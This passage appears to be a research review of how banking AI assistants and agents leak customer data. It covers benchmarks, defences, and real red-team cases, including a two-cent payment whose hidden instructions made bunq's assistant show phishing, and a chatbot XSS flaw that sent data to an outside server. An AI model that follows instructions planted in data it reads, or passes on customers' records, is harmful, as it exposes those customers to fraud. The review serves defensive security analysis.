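GPT-5.4 Nano also acted as the judge, reading each conversation and checking it against requirements written for that scenario. The scenarios have 334 requirements in total, about three each, and the agent has to meet all of those for a scenario to pass it. Typical requirements are that the agent reveals no protected details, recognises the warning sign of fraud and gives the correct reason if it passes the caller to a human, so it could fail a scenario without leaking anything.

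The judge can also miss a leak. If an agent reads out a customer's phone number and then politely refuses everything else, the judge might pass it because of the cautious ending. Pai and Xian have designed automatic checks of the agent's actions and disclosures to catch such cases, but did not use them for these results. The published rates could therefore overstate or understate leakage.

All the callers in FraudBench are fraudsters, so the results do not show how an agent would treat honest customers. An agent that sent every caller to a human might score well but be of no use to the bank. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) tests a customer support agent with both attackers and honest customers. In two of its scenarios, someone uses urgency or a manager's supposed approval to try to get around identity checks, and in a third a genuine customer passes the checks and asks for a refund, so an agent has to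 treat these people differently to do well.

The scores also depended on how much help the agent had finding the bank's policies. In the main test, it received the relevant documents directly from a search. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them among all 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Pai and Xian attribute this drop to the search. However, only 21 scenarios come with a list of the correct documents, and the model attempted each scenario once per setting, so some of the drop may have other causes. The lower score is probably closer to what a bank would see, since its agent would also have to find the right policy.

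### Identity and authorisation

Pai and Xian write that "authentication is not authorization", meaning that a caller who proves their identity may still not be entitled to what they request. In their simulated bank, a caller passes the basic identity check by giving two of four personal details correctly, which someone who has bought stolen customer data could do.

Even a caller who is truthful about their identity may lack permission. In one scenario, a change to a person's role takes effect only after 48 hours. The caller meets every other condition but makes the request before then, so the agent should refuse. Suppose a company has just added a bookkeeper to its bank account. The bookkeeper could answer every identity question truthfully and still have no right to see the company's statements until the 48 hours had passed.

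Earlier messages can also make an otherwise acceptable request suspicious. In another scenario, the caller gives a recovery code that is almost right, then immediately gives the exact one. A correct code would normally be enough, but the near miss suggests that the caller is guessing. An agent that checks only the latest message would accept the code.

Ordinary software could enforce the 48-hour rule, because it only needs to compare two timestamps. It would be risky to leave such a rule to a model that has to find it in a policy document and apply it under pressure from the caller. The near-miss code is harder to handle with fixed rules, although a bank could lock the account after a set number of wrong attempts.

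### Client data that passes between agents

Some firms divide work among several agents, which send each other messages that the customer never sees. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) built a portfolio-management application of this kind for *AgentLeak*. One agent researches investments, another analyses the client's finances and a third writes the advice. The client data include a bank account number, tax bracket and trading history.

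The researchers built the application with deliberate flaws. It put personal data in the agents' instructions, passed the client's full financial profile from one agent to the next, and told the agents to check the account number by entering it into a calculator tool. The researchers ran it once with each of five models.

| Model | Final answer | Messages between agents | Sent to tools | Returned by tools | Shared memory |
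|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The figures are the number of leaked items. Each model leaked between five and eight items, none of them in the answer the client would read, so a bank that checked only those answers would have missed them all. The paper states that every model sent sensitive data to tools, but by its own counts GPT-4o did not. Because each model was run only once and the flaws were built in on purpose, the experiment shows how hidden leaks can happen but not how common they are.

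El Yagoubi and colleagues also ran a much larger test of 1,000 scenarios, 250 of them financial. In 19.8% of the financial runs, the final answer included data it should have left out. In another 44.9%, data leaked only in the agents' messages or shared memory. In total, about 65% of the financial runs had a leak somewhere.

The researchers counted any unnecessary detail in a message as a leak, even if both agents belonged to the same firm, so most of these events would not be leaks in the ordinary sense. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive details, and the task needed only three. The researchers distinguish between breaking a rule against sharing more data than necessary, increasing the risk of a later breach, and exposing data to an outsider. Their test mainly measures the first. The extra copies can still do harm if the bank keeps the messages in poorly protected logs or if an attacker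 gains control of one of the agents.

Across all four industries in the test, agents put unnecessary data in their messages in 69% of runs without an attack and in 66% to 71% of runs with one, so attackers were not the main cause of the oversharing. The agents seem to have passed on everything they had because nothing told or forced them to select what to share.

Filtering the final answer does not stop agents from leaking data to each other. In one set of scenarios without attacks, a filter reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 1%, but leaks between agents stayed at 31%. The researchers then built a filter for the agents' messages and shared memory and tried it on 120 scenarios, 30 of them financial. It reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A bank might well accept that drop, although it could often avoid it by not giving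 the research agent the client's account number.

### Privacy tasks in a bank with two agents

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which one agent plans the work and another carries it out. They reused AgentDojo's four settings, one of which is a bank, and wrote ten privacy attacks for each. An attacker who simply typed the request succeeded 69% to 80.5% of the time, depending on which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 models ran the two agents.

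Those rates combine the bank with an office, a travel service and a messaging system, and the paper gives no separate rate for the bank. A combined rate of 75% is 30 successes in 40 tasks, which could include all ten banking tasks or none.

The banking tasks also may not all describe real leaks. In Dong and colleagues' example, the user claims that someone has hacked their account and urgently asks for all of their data, including a file that contains a PIN. A genuine customer might ask for much the same thing, and if the user is an impostor, the main failure happened at login. The test also counts the attack as successful if the agent retrieves all the data, even if it then refuses to show the data to the user.

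The researchers also assumed a much more powerful attacker, who could alter the messages between the agents or their system prompts. Privacy attacks on the messages succeeded about 53% to 73% of the time with GPT-5 models, and worked best when the attacker changed what the planning agent received. A bank's customers could not normally alter these messages or prompts. A dishonest engineer or a hacked supplier might be able to, but they might also be able to read the customer records directly.

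### Why these rates cannot be ranked

GPT-5.4's 0% in Sakib and colleagues' test and the 73% to 78% for GPT-5 models in PEAR come from different kinds of attack, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI fixed data leakage. In Sakib and colleagues' test, a stranger hid text in a tool's results while an honest customer used the bank. In PEAR, the attacker was the user and asked for the data openly.

| Test | Attacker | What counts against the agent | Who decides |
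|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | An outsider who plants text | Revealing any of the requested details | A program |
| Sakib and colleagues | An outsider who plants text, or someone who controls a tool | Carrying out the attacker's goal, such as a payment | A program |
| Pai and Xian | A dishonest caller | Missing any requirement, including a warning sign of fraud | A language model |
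| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Nobody in half of the scenarios | Passing on any detail that the task does not need | Pattern matching and a language model |
| Dong and colleagues | The user, or someone with access to the agents' messages or instructions | In the banking example, retrieving or showing the data | A program |

The researchers also chose how difficult to make their tests. Pai and Xian wrote some scenarios in which the caller satisfies every rule but one, because easy scenarios would not reveal differences between models. El Yagoubi and colleagues gave each task far more data than it needed. The results depend on these choices, because adding twenty easy scenarios to either test would raise every model's score without making any bank safer.

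These tests don't measure how often an agent would leak data at a real bank, where most callers are honest. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attempt to get another customer's data, and the agent fails to stop a fifth of these attempts. It would then leak data in one conversation in 50,000. The same agent would defend 80% of scenarios in a test like FraudBench, where every caller is an attacker. Most of these simulations also leave out controls that a real bank may have, such as login checks, limits on what each tool returns and staff who investigate unusual activity.

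However, real attackers may be more capable than simulated ones. Alizadeh and colleagues mainly used one generic wording, and choosing the best of four wordings for each task raised the success rate by another 2.5 percentage points. Pai and Xian used a small model as the caller because models with stronger safety training often refused to play a fraudster. A criminal could try many approaches, keep the ones that work and use them on thousands of accounts, so the number of attempts would probably rise once an attack became known.

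## Incidents, security tests and surveys of deployed systems

In 2026, security researchers published successful attacks on the AI assistants of two banks. The same year, an American bank disclosed that customer data had reached an outside AI tool, and several large banks reportedly found customers' own AI agents inside accounts. None of these is a confirmed case of someone using prompts to extract other customers' records from a financial firm's model.

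### The two-cent transfer at bunq

The first attack was on the assistant of bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a controlled demonstration by their security company, Blue41. The company sent a payment of €0.02 with instructions hidden in its description. When the recipient asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the bank's software put the payment description into the model's context along with the other records. The assistant then displayed a message that looked like a genuine request from bunq to log in again.

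The message was phishing, an attempt to trick someone into revealing a password or other secret. Most phishing emails are generic because the sender knows little about the recipient. This message could mention real payments because the assistant had the customer's transactions in its context. It also appeared inside the bank's own app, where customers have little reason to be suspicious.

The test was a successful indirect prompt injection, because a stranger could control part of what a real bank's assistant told a customer. It was not context leakage, since it did not show that the stranger could read the customer's data. Any transaction details would have appeared only on the customer's own screen, and Vissers and Van hamme report no theft of customer data. An attacker would still have needed the customer to fall for the false request.

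A similar attack might have leaked data more directly. Vissers and Van hamme write that the same weakness allows different attacks depending on what an assistant can do. One remedy they discussed with bunq was to restrict the links its assistant could show. A link's web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The case study does not mention any test of such a leak.

The bank's guardrails missed the attack because the payment description did not look malicious on its own. In Blue41's illustration, a filter easily caught a crude injection, but a more carefully written injection was hard to distinguish from ordinary transaction data. It became dangerous only when the assistant read it with the customer's other records.

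Vissers and Van hamme suggested several fixes, including keeping unnecessary payment descriptions out of the assistant's context and monitoring it for unusual answers. They and bunq then confirmed that the bank's changes had resolved the problem. Vissers and Van hamme do not say which changes the bank made or how many new attacks they tried afterwards, so it is hard to judge how well the fix would work against attacks worded differently.

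Blue41 sells software that monitors AI agents, so it benefits from the conclusion that filters are not enough. It also published a version of the case study that omits bunq's name and ends by inviting firms to book a call. bunq does not seem to have made a public statement in English or Dutch. The main finding is still credible, since Blue41 named a bank that could contradict it, and researchers have found the same weakness in simulated banks. But without a success rate, it is unclear how often the attack worked.

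The case is also poor evidence about any particular model, because Vissers and Van hamme name neither the assistant nor the model they tested. According to Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude*, bunq built its assistant, Finn, with Claude models, and Finn resolves about 80% of support requests automatically.

### A flaw in a business bank's chatbot

The second attack did get data out of a bank, although the data belonged to the testers. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a security firm's test of the chatbot at its own business bank, which it does not name. The chatbot could look up customer data and carry out actions such as adding a payee.

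The bank's web page did not always treat the chatbot's answers as plain text, so the customer's browser could run code in an answer with the customer's login. This type of flaw, called cross-site scripting, is much older than language models, but the chatbot gave outsiders a new way to exploit it. In the demonstration, the code fetched the account holder's email address from the bank's systems and sent it to an outside server.

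This is a borderline case of prompt-based leakage because the model did not disclose the email address in its answer but produced the code that fetched it. The difference would matter little to a customer. According to Positive Security, nothing limited what the code could do, and the bank's extra identity checks were the only remaining obstacle to emptying the account.

The testers tried two ways for an outsider to get the code into the chatbot's answer: an invoice that the customer uploads, and the reference on a bank transfer. The evidence for the transfer is weaker because the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own question, to avoid sending many test payments through a live bank. A real victim would not do this, so the test does not fully support Positive Security's claim that a customer could lose control of their session just by asking for the month's transactions.

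Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and sent a reminder on 15 July. The bank acknowledged the report that afternoon and announced a fix about two and a half hours later. A quick retest suggested that the fix worked. Bank staff had at first classified the flaw as affecting only the user who typed the text. That would be reasonable for an ordinary web form, but a chatbot also reads text written by other people.

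The chatbot also forwarded one test conversation to a human agent. If the software used by the bank's staff had the same flaw, an attacker might have gained an employee's much wider access to customer records. The testers did not try this.

These two tests cannot show how many banks have similar flaws. Security firms have little reason to publicise tests that find nothing, and outsiders can test a bank's assistant only if they have an account there. Positive Security found its flaw easily, seeing the first sign within two minutes, but says other testers had stayed away because they needed a particular business account.

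### The Community Bank disclosure

In May 2026, the parent company of Community Bank, a small bank in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, reported that customer data had reached an AI tool without any attack. It disclosed the incident in CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | The bank learned that someone had handled customer information with an unauthorised AI application |
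| 7 May | The parent company judged the incident material, meaning important enough to matter to investors |
| 11 May | The parent company filed its report |
| 8 June | The trade newspaper American Banker published the bank's further explanation |

The exposed data included customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The incident did not disrupt the bank's services. The parent company expected no material effect on its finances, but judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes the filing as the first of its kind to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool rather than an outside attack.

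CB Financial Services did not name the AI tool, say how many customers were affected or explain how the data got into it. A month later, *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reported that an employee had uploaded the data, and that the bank said it had contacted the tool's vendor before a model could train on the data.

The data was exposed when the employee sent the file to an outside chatbot, not through a prompt that extracted it from a model. Filters on the bank's own assistant could not have prevented this, because the employee used a different product.

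The upload could still have led to training-data leakage. If the vendor had trained a model on the file, especially over several passes, another user might have extracted some of the Social Security numbers from the model.

If the bank did reach the vendor in time, it kept the file from being used for training, but that alone would not remove the file from the vendor's storage, logs or backups. Outsiders cannot easily check the bank's version of events without knowing who the vendor is.

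Public databases of AI incidents can make other data breaches look like leaks from a model. The OECD's incident monitor classes *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application* as an "AI incident" because, according to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the use of an AI system directly led to harm. The label is defensible, but counting these entries would give a wrong estimate of how often models reveal customer data.

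### Surveys and studies of behaviour

Employees at many firms enter sensitive information into outside chatbots. The security company Harmonic Security analyzed more than 176,000 prompts from about 8,000 users of tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the business news site Zawya. In the first quarter of 2025, about 6.7% of the prompts contained sensitive information (roughly 11,800 prompts, or an average of 1.5 per user).

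These figures cover much more than customers' financial records. About 30% of the sensitive data was legal and financial material, such as merger plans and sales forecasts. The rest included payroll details, computer code, and customers' card numbers and transactions. Zawya gives no separate figure for customer data or for financial firms. Harmonic, like Blue41, is a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

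Harmonic measured what people typed, whether or not a model later disclosed it. A prompt containing a card number counts as sensitive even if the provider deletes it the same day and no one else sees it.

Customer surveys measure leakage even less directly. bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) presents the bank's own research on Irish consumers, which it published five weeks before Blue41's case study. Respondents ranked fraud prevention as what they most wanted from AI in banking. The results show how much people trust such assistants, and the bank used them to promote Finn. If customers trust a bank's assistant more than other chatbots, they may be more likely to believe a phishing message that appears in it.

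The Bank of England survey described earlier was more relevant because it covered whether firms test for leakage. But firms that test do not necessarily have fewer leaks. To measure leakage, a survey would have to ask firms how many conversations they had checked against their customer records and how many of those conversations contained someone else's data.

### Customers' own agents in bank accounts

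Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios on 22 October that major American banks had detected other companies' AI agents in customer accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a login, although most banks require people to log in themselves. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without the customer's instructions. Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy*, 2026) that in many cases customers had simply shared a login with an agent the bank had not vetted.

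The Axios report relies largely on unnamed sources, who said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. A spokesperson for the bank disputed part of the report, saying the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." Both statements could be true, since an agent that a customer has given access is not necessarily rogue.

An agent with a customer's login can read almost everything the customer can, which may include years of payments and the payees' account details. The agent passes this data to a model that another company runs. The bank cannot control what else enters that model's context, how long the other company keeps the data or what the agent does with it.

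The same agent may also read the customer's emails and browse the web. An outsider could plant text in an email or web page to try to make the agent send account data elsewhere, much as in the simulated tests of indirect injection. This could happen even if the bank's own assistant had no flaws, because the attack would not involve that assistant.

Mills reports that most banks already give agents read-only access or are moving towards it. Banks have long given similar access to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Read-only access should stop an agent from moving money, but the agent could still leak the data it reads. A properly designed connection would protect privacy through other features, such as letting the bank share only the last three months of transactions or cut off a particular agent. The bank can't easily do either when the agent logs in with the customer's password.

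Bank of America emailed customers in October to warn them against sharing their passwords with AI tools. The email told customers that they were responsible for any resulting activity, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Bank of America Kindly Asks That You Don't Share Your Password* (2026). Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, notes that this responsibility is subject to consumer protection rules.

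In September, NatWest, Bank of America and others also warned that agents that shop for customers could increase the risk of fraud and privacy breaches, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but banks also have a commercial interest in keeping customers in their own apps. None of these accounts describes a confirmed leak of customer data through a personal agent.

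A hijacked personal agent would normally expose one customer's account, while a shared document store could expose thousands. But if many customers used the same agent, an attacker could still expose a large number of accounts by reusing one successful method.

### Why no confirmed extraction case is public

A brief news search on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed public case of someone using prompts to extract customer records from a financial firm's model. *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes breaches that exposed loan systems and customer data, but the suspicion was that the attackers had used AI to break in, not that a bank's model had revealed the data. A more thorough search would cover court records, regulators' decisions and news in more languages.

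Even a thorough search could miss most leaks, because a leak can look like a normal answer. If an assistant tells a caller someone else's balance, the reply has the same form as a correct one. To recognise the leak later, the bank would need a record of who asked, which customer's data entered the context and what the model answered.

Mills's sources said that many banks could not tell whether a personal agent's activity in an account was what the customer wanted. One executive described struggling to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had got into the account by itself.

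Firms also do not have to publish every leak they find. A listed American company files a report like Community Bank's only if it judges the incident material. A leak of one customer's statement would rarely meet that standard, although the bank might have to inform the customer or a regulator privately. Unlisted firms generally do not file such reports. Positive Security published a detailed account of the flaw it found at a bank, but the bank remains anonymous.

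A simple calculation shows how little the absence of public cases can rule out. Suppose that each leak has a 1% chance of becoming publicly confirmed, independently of the others. If there had been 100 leaks, the chance that none of them became public would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If each leak had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would have to be about 300 leaks before the chance that none became public fell to 5%. If each had a 10% chance, about 30 leaks would be enough. Nobody knows how likely a leak is to become public, and the chance probably differs greatly between a single account balance sent to the wrong person and the theft of a whole document store.

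The absence of reported cases is better evidence against very large leaks than against small ones. If someone had copied the records of 100,000 customers, the fraud, notification letters and lawsuits would be hard to hide. Community Bank's incident became public six days after the bank discovered it, even though no misuse of the data was reported.

Attackers may also have had few opportunities so far. The Bank of England survey found that few British firms use agents to communicate automatically with customers. Outsiders cannot question an assistant that only employees can use. The number of targets will grow if firms carry out their plans.

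The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in June 2026, in an article linked to by Positive Security, that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts. The hackers did not extract stored records, but a criminal who took over a customer's account through a bank's assistant could read the victim's statements on the ordinary account pages.

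## Tests of the protections that firms add

A bank can protect customer data before it reaches a model, when the model requests a record, during fine-tuning, and when an answer leaves the system. Researchers have tested filters and defences against prompt injection fairly often, but have published much less on simpler measures, such as giving the model less data.

### Keeping data out

A model cannot reveal a record that never entered its weights or context, so leaving data out is the most certain protection. FS-ISAC advises firms to choose data separately for each use and never to assume that approval for one use covers another. For example, a bank might approve call transcripts for a tool that sorts complaints, then reuse them for a customer chatbot, which has a different audience. FS-ISAC also warns that harmless details can become sensitive when combined. A postcode, employer and salary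 might together identify one person.

If a firm needs the text, it can remove the personal details first. However, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, note that attackers can still reconstruct removed details with high accuracy from the surrounding text. For example, a complaint with the name blacked out may still mention a village, a job and the date of a court hearing.

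A firm can also use data about invented customers. FS-ISAC suggests this for developers' first experiments, but says they should consider real data for the model that goes into service. If they switch to real data, the model would no longer have this protection when it answers users.

### Access rules outside the model

A bank can tell its assistant in the system prompt to show customers only their own records, or program its database to enforce the login check described earlier. The instruction only makes a leak less likely, while the database check keeps other customers' records from reaching the model.

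*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its legitimate powers. Engineers fixed a related weakness in databases, called SQL injection, by separating commands from the text that users type. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that the same fix does not work inside a language model because an instruction in ordinary language can look just like data, whereas database commands have a strict grammar.

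One proposed standard requires a check outside the language model to cover every request, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A bank can test such a check directly by logging in as one customer and requesting another's record from the database. The result should be the same every time, so the bank does not need thousands of prompts to estimate a leakage rate.

Agents need more flexible rules, because the right permissions depend on the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and values. If a customer asks an agent to email a statement to her accountant, a rule can allow emails only to the accountant's address. The tool filter described earlier can only allow or block the whole email tool.

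A language model drafts Progent's rules from the customer's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. Ordinary software checks whether each change would widen the agent's permissions. It applies narrower rules automatically and sends wider ones for approval. In the AgentDojo benchmark, 6% of changes needed approval.

Across AgentDojo's four settings, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful. In this test, the researchers automatically approved every rule that widened the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

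Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than the standard one. That is encouraging, but they tried only one such attack, on a weak model.

### What access rules leave exposed

An access rule works only when the information it relies on is accurate, so it will not stop an impostor with a stolen password or correct a misfiled letter. It will also give an employee everything their role allows.

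Shi and colleagues acknowledge that checks on tool calls also miss harmful text in the answer. The two-cent attack on bunq's assistant changed only the message on the customer's screen, so a check like Progent's would probably not have stopped it.

Many of these systems also restrict harmful actions better than they protect privacy. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs that enforce rules outside the model. All seven restricted harmful actions, but four offered only partial protection for confidential data. Information can escape even through a permitted action. If an agent contacts an outside service only when a customer has missed a payment, the contact reveals the missed payment even if the message is blank.

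### Protecting fine-tuned models

Access rules cannot separate customers' data inside a model's weights, and the training methods that Szep and colleagues tested protected it unevenly. Segal and colleagues propose a different method, supported by a mathematical proof:

1. Divide the training records into two halves and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each.
2. For each next token, keep only the ten most influential changes that fine-tuning made to each copy, and reset the other tokens to the original model's values.
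3. Give each token the lower of its two scores from the copies, then rescale the results into probabilities.

The score is a relative probability:

relative probability = probability of the token ÷ geometric mean of all the tokens' probabilities.

Segal and colleagues illustrate the benefit of relative probabilities with ten possible outputs, which could be the candidates for the next digit of an account number. Suppose one copy has memorised the digit and gives it a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%. The other copy has never seen the number and gives every digit 10%. Taking the lower of the two ordinary probabilities for each digit and rescaling would still give the true digit 53%. Using relative probabilities reduces this to 15%, not far above the 10% of a random guess.

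The researchers tested the full method mainly on Llama 2 7B, an older open model. One dataset paired invented names with ten-digit identity numbers, and the attacker supplied a name and tried to get the matching number.

| Test | Unprotected model | Protected model | Unprotected model on records it never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete identity numbers recovered | 73% | Under 0.1% | Almost none |
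| Average digits recovered | 7.4 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Average exposure of planted secrets | 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Next tokens of training abstracts recovered | 84% | 46% | 38% |

Protection did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on new text. Some traces of the training data remained, since the attacker still recovered tokens from the mathematics abstracts more often than from unseen ones. The 73% is not a normal leakage rate, because the researchers trained the models for 50 passes to encourage memorisation.

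### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that at least one of the two copies has never seen a given sensitive example or anything equivalent to it. A bank could easily break this assumption. If a customer's account number appears in n records and the bank splits its records at random, the chance that all n land in the same half is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

If two records contain a customer's number, there is a 50% chance that both fall in the same half of the training data. With four records, the chance that all fall in the same half is 12.5%, so both copies of the model would probably learn the number. Segal and colleagues suggest keeping similar examples in the same half. To do this, a bank would have to find every record that mentions the customer, including a spouse's complaint. This is much easier if the bank has tagged its text with customers' names, as FS-ISAC recommends.

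The proof also covers only how much a record can raise the probability of its next token. For rare tokens, the limit is an increase of about 5%, multiplied by another factor that the researchers expect to be small in practice. This limits extraction only under the assumption that attackers can do no better than compare the model's probabilities with those of a similar model that never saw the record. Segal and colleagues say it is not yet known when this assumption holds.

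The protection comes from combining the copies, but each copy may still have memorised its own half of the records. A thief or employee who obtained one copy's weights could attack that copy directly. The bank would also have to run three models for every token, although it could run them in parallel.

### Stopping data from acting as instructions

The evidence that better prompts help against prompt injection is weak, although FS-ISAC lists such attacks among the problems that can arise when a model has too little instruction. Firms can mark outside text with delimiters or train a model to ignore instructions in it, but determined attackers often get past both. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against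 most of the defences.

Even a fairly resistant model can fail under repeated attack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be about 99%, so some of the tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

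Other designs limit what outside text can do even if the model follows instructions in it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six. In one, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the plan is to read a bill and make a payment, text in the bill cannot make the agent also email a stranger, but it might still influence the details of the payment.

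*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels each piece of data by whether the firm trusts its source and who may read it. The labels carry over to anything an agent produces from the data. If an agent summarises a couple's joint statement together with the husband's private loan file, only the husband may read the summary, because only he may read both sources.

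FIDES keeps untrusted text in a store and shows the main model only a placeholder. The main model can pass the placeholder to a tool without reading the text. A separate model with no tools can read the text and extract what the task needs. If the main model must read the text, FIDES blocks sensitive actions such as payments from then on.

### What separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo's simulated bank using GPT-4o.

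| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary agent with rules enforced | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES without enforcement | 7 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with rules enforced | 0 | 52.5% |

A better model would probably not recover most of the lost usefulness. By the researchers' classification, an ideal model following these rules would be guaranteed to complete only nine of the 16 banking tasks, or 56%. In the other seven, the right action depends on data the agent must read first, for example when a customer asks it to follow the instructions in a file. FIDES cannot distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so it blocks many of the actions.

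The rules can also produce odd behaviour. In one task, the customer asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent noticed a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment descriptions. The rules allowed this because the agent had read only trusted amounts and dates.

The zero in the table also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every data field used in AgentDojo's attacks as untrusted. A bank would have to work out which fields an outsider could write in, and if it missed one, such as a payment reference, an attack could get through.

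Asking the customer to approve blocked actions would restore some usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the agent plans around the rules and can ask the user to approve a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. These changes reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But the researchers counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed the user would say yes. A user who approves an email without noticing a hidden instruction would also approve that instruction.

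### A harder test

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested ten defences on 60 longer tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Some tasks used banking tools, but none of the three settings was a bank. Every task required the agent to change its plan as it went along and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

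| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Delimiters around outside text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2, an injection filter | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI, an injection filter | 0% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT, which can revise its plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |

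CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, so it would be useless to a bank's customers. Progent had kept agents useful in AgentDojo, but this test had many more tools, and Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions among them. Of the strict designs, DRIFT offered the best compromise between security and usefulness, but it prevented the agent from completing almost half the tasks that it could complete unprotected.

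The test put the strict designs at some disadvantage because Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which a bank could allow. A bank that needs only a few fixed services, such as showing a balance or freezing a card, could also use a strict design with much less loss of usefulness than these open-ended tasks suggest. However, the attacks were fairly weak, so the security figures may be too favourable.

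### The Bank of New York's filter

Filters check the messages going into a model or the answers coming out. *A Guardrail Framework for Sensitive Financial Information Protection*, presented by Yekrangi, Chatbri and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes GARD, a filter they built at the Bank of New York. They first sorted sensitive financial information into ten categories.

| Category | Examples |
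|---|---|
| Personal identity | Names, addresses, Social Security numbers |
| Financial accounts | Account numbers, balances, transaction histories |
| Payment cards | Card numbers, expiry dates, security codes |
| Customer finances | Credit scores, income, tax returns |
| Other non-public personal information | Details a customer gives to obtain a service |
| Business information | Trade secrets, merger plans |
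| Regulation and compliance | Reports of suspicious activity |
| Authentication and security | Security answers, fingerprints |
| Health-related finances | Medical bills, health insurance numbers |
| Other | Trust documents, powers of attorney |

The researchers assembled 17,495 examples. Language models generated 15,360 of them, and the other 2,135 were real prompts from the bank's internal assistant, Eliza. The researchers classed 10,098 examples as risky because they contained sensitive information or asked for it. GARD converts each text into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier labels the text as risky or not. During training, a second network produced artificial examples to make classification harder.

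The test of the filter used 1,902 risky and 1,650 harmless examples. Recall is the share of risky examples that a filter flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Azure Content Safety, standard settings | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Azure Content Safety with a list of sensitive categories | 0.37 | 1.00 |

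The comparison shows that a bank should not rely on a general safety filter to protect account numbers, but it does not compare the products fairly. The commercial filters mainly look for content such as hate speech and violence, and Azure's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.37 when the researchers gave it a list of what to look for. GARD also had an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same collection as the test. A comparison with products made to detect personal data would have been fairer.

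### What synthetic test data can show

The test shows that GARD can recognise the kinds of text its developers thought of. It is weaker evidence of how well GARD handles real messages, which may contain misspellings, half an account number or a confidential fact in unusual words. Yekrangi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more validation with real data.

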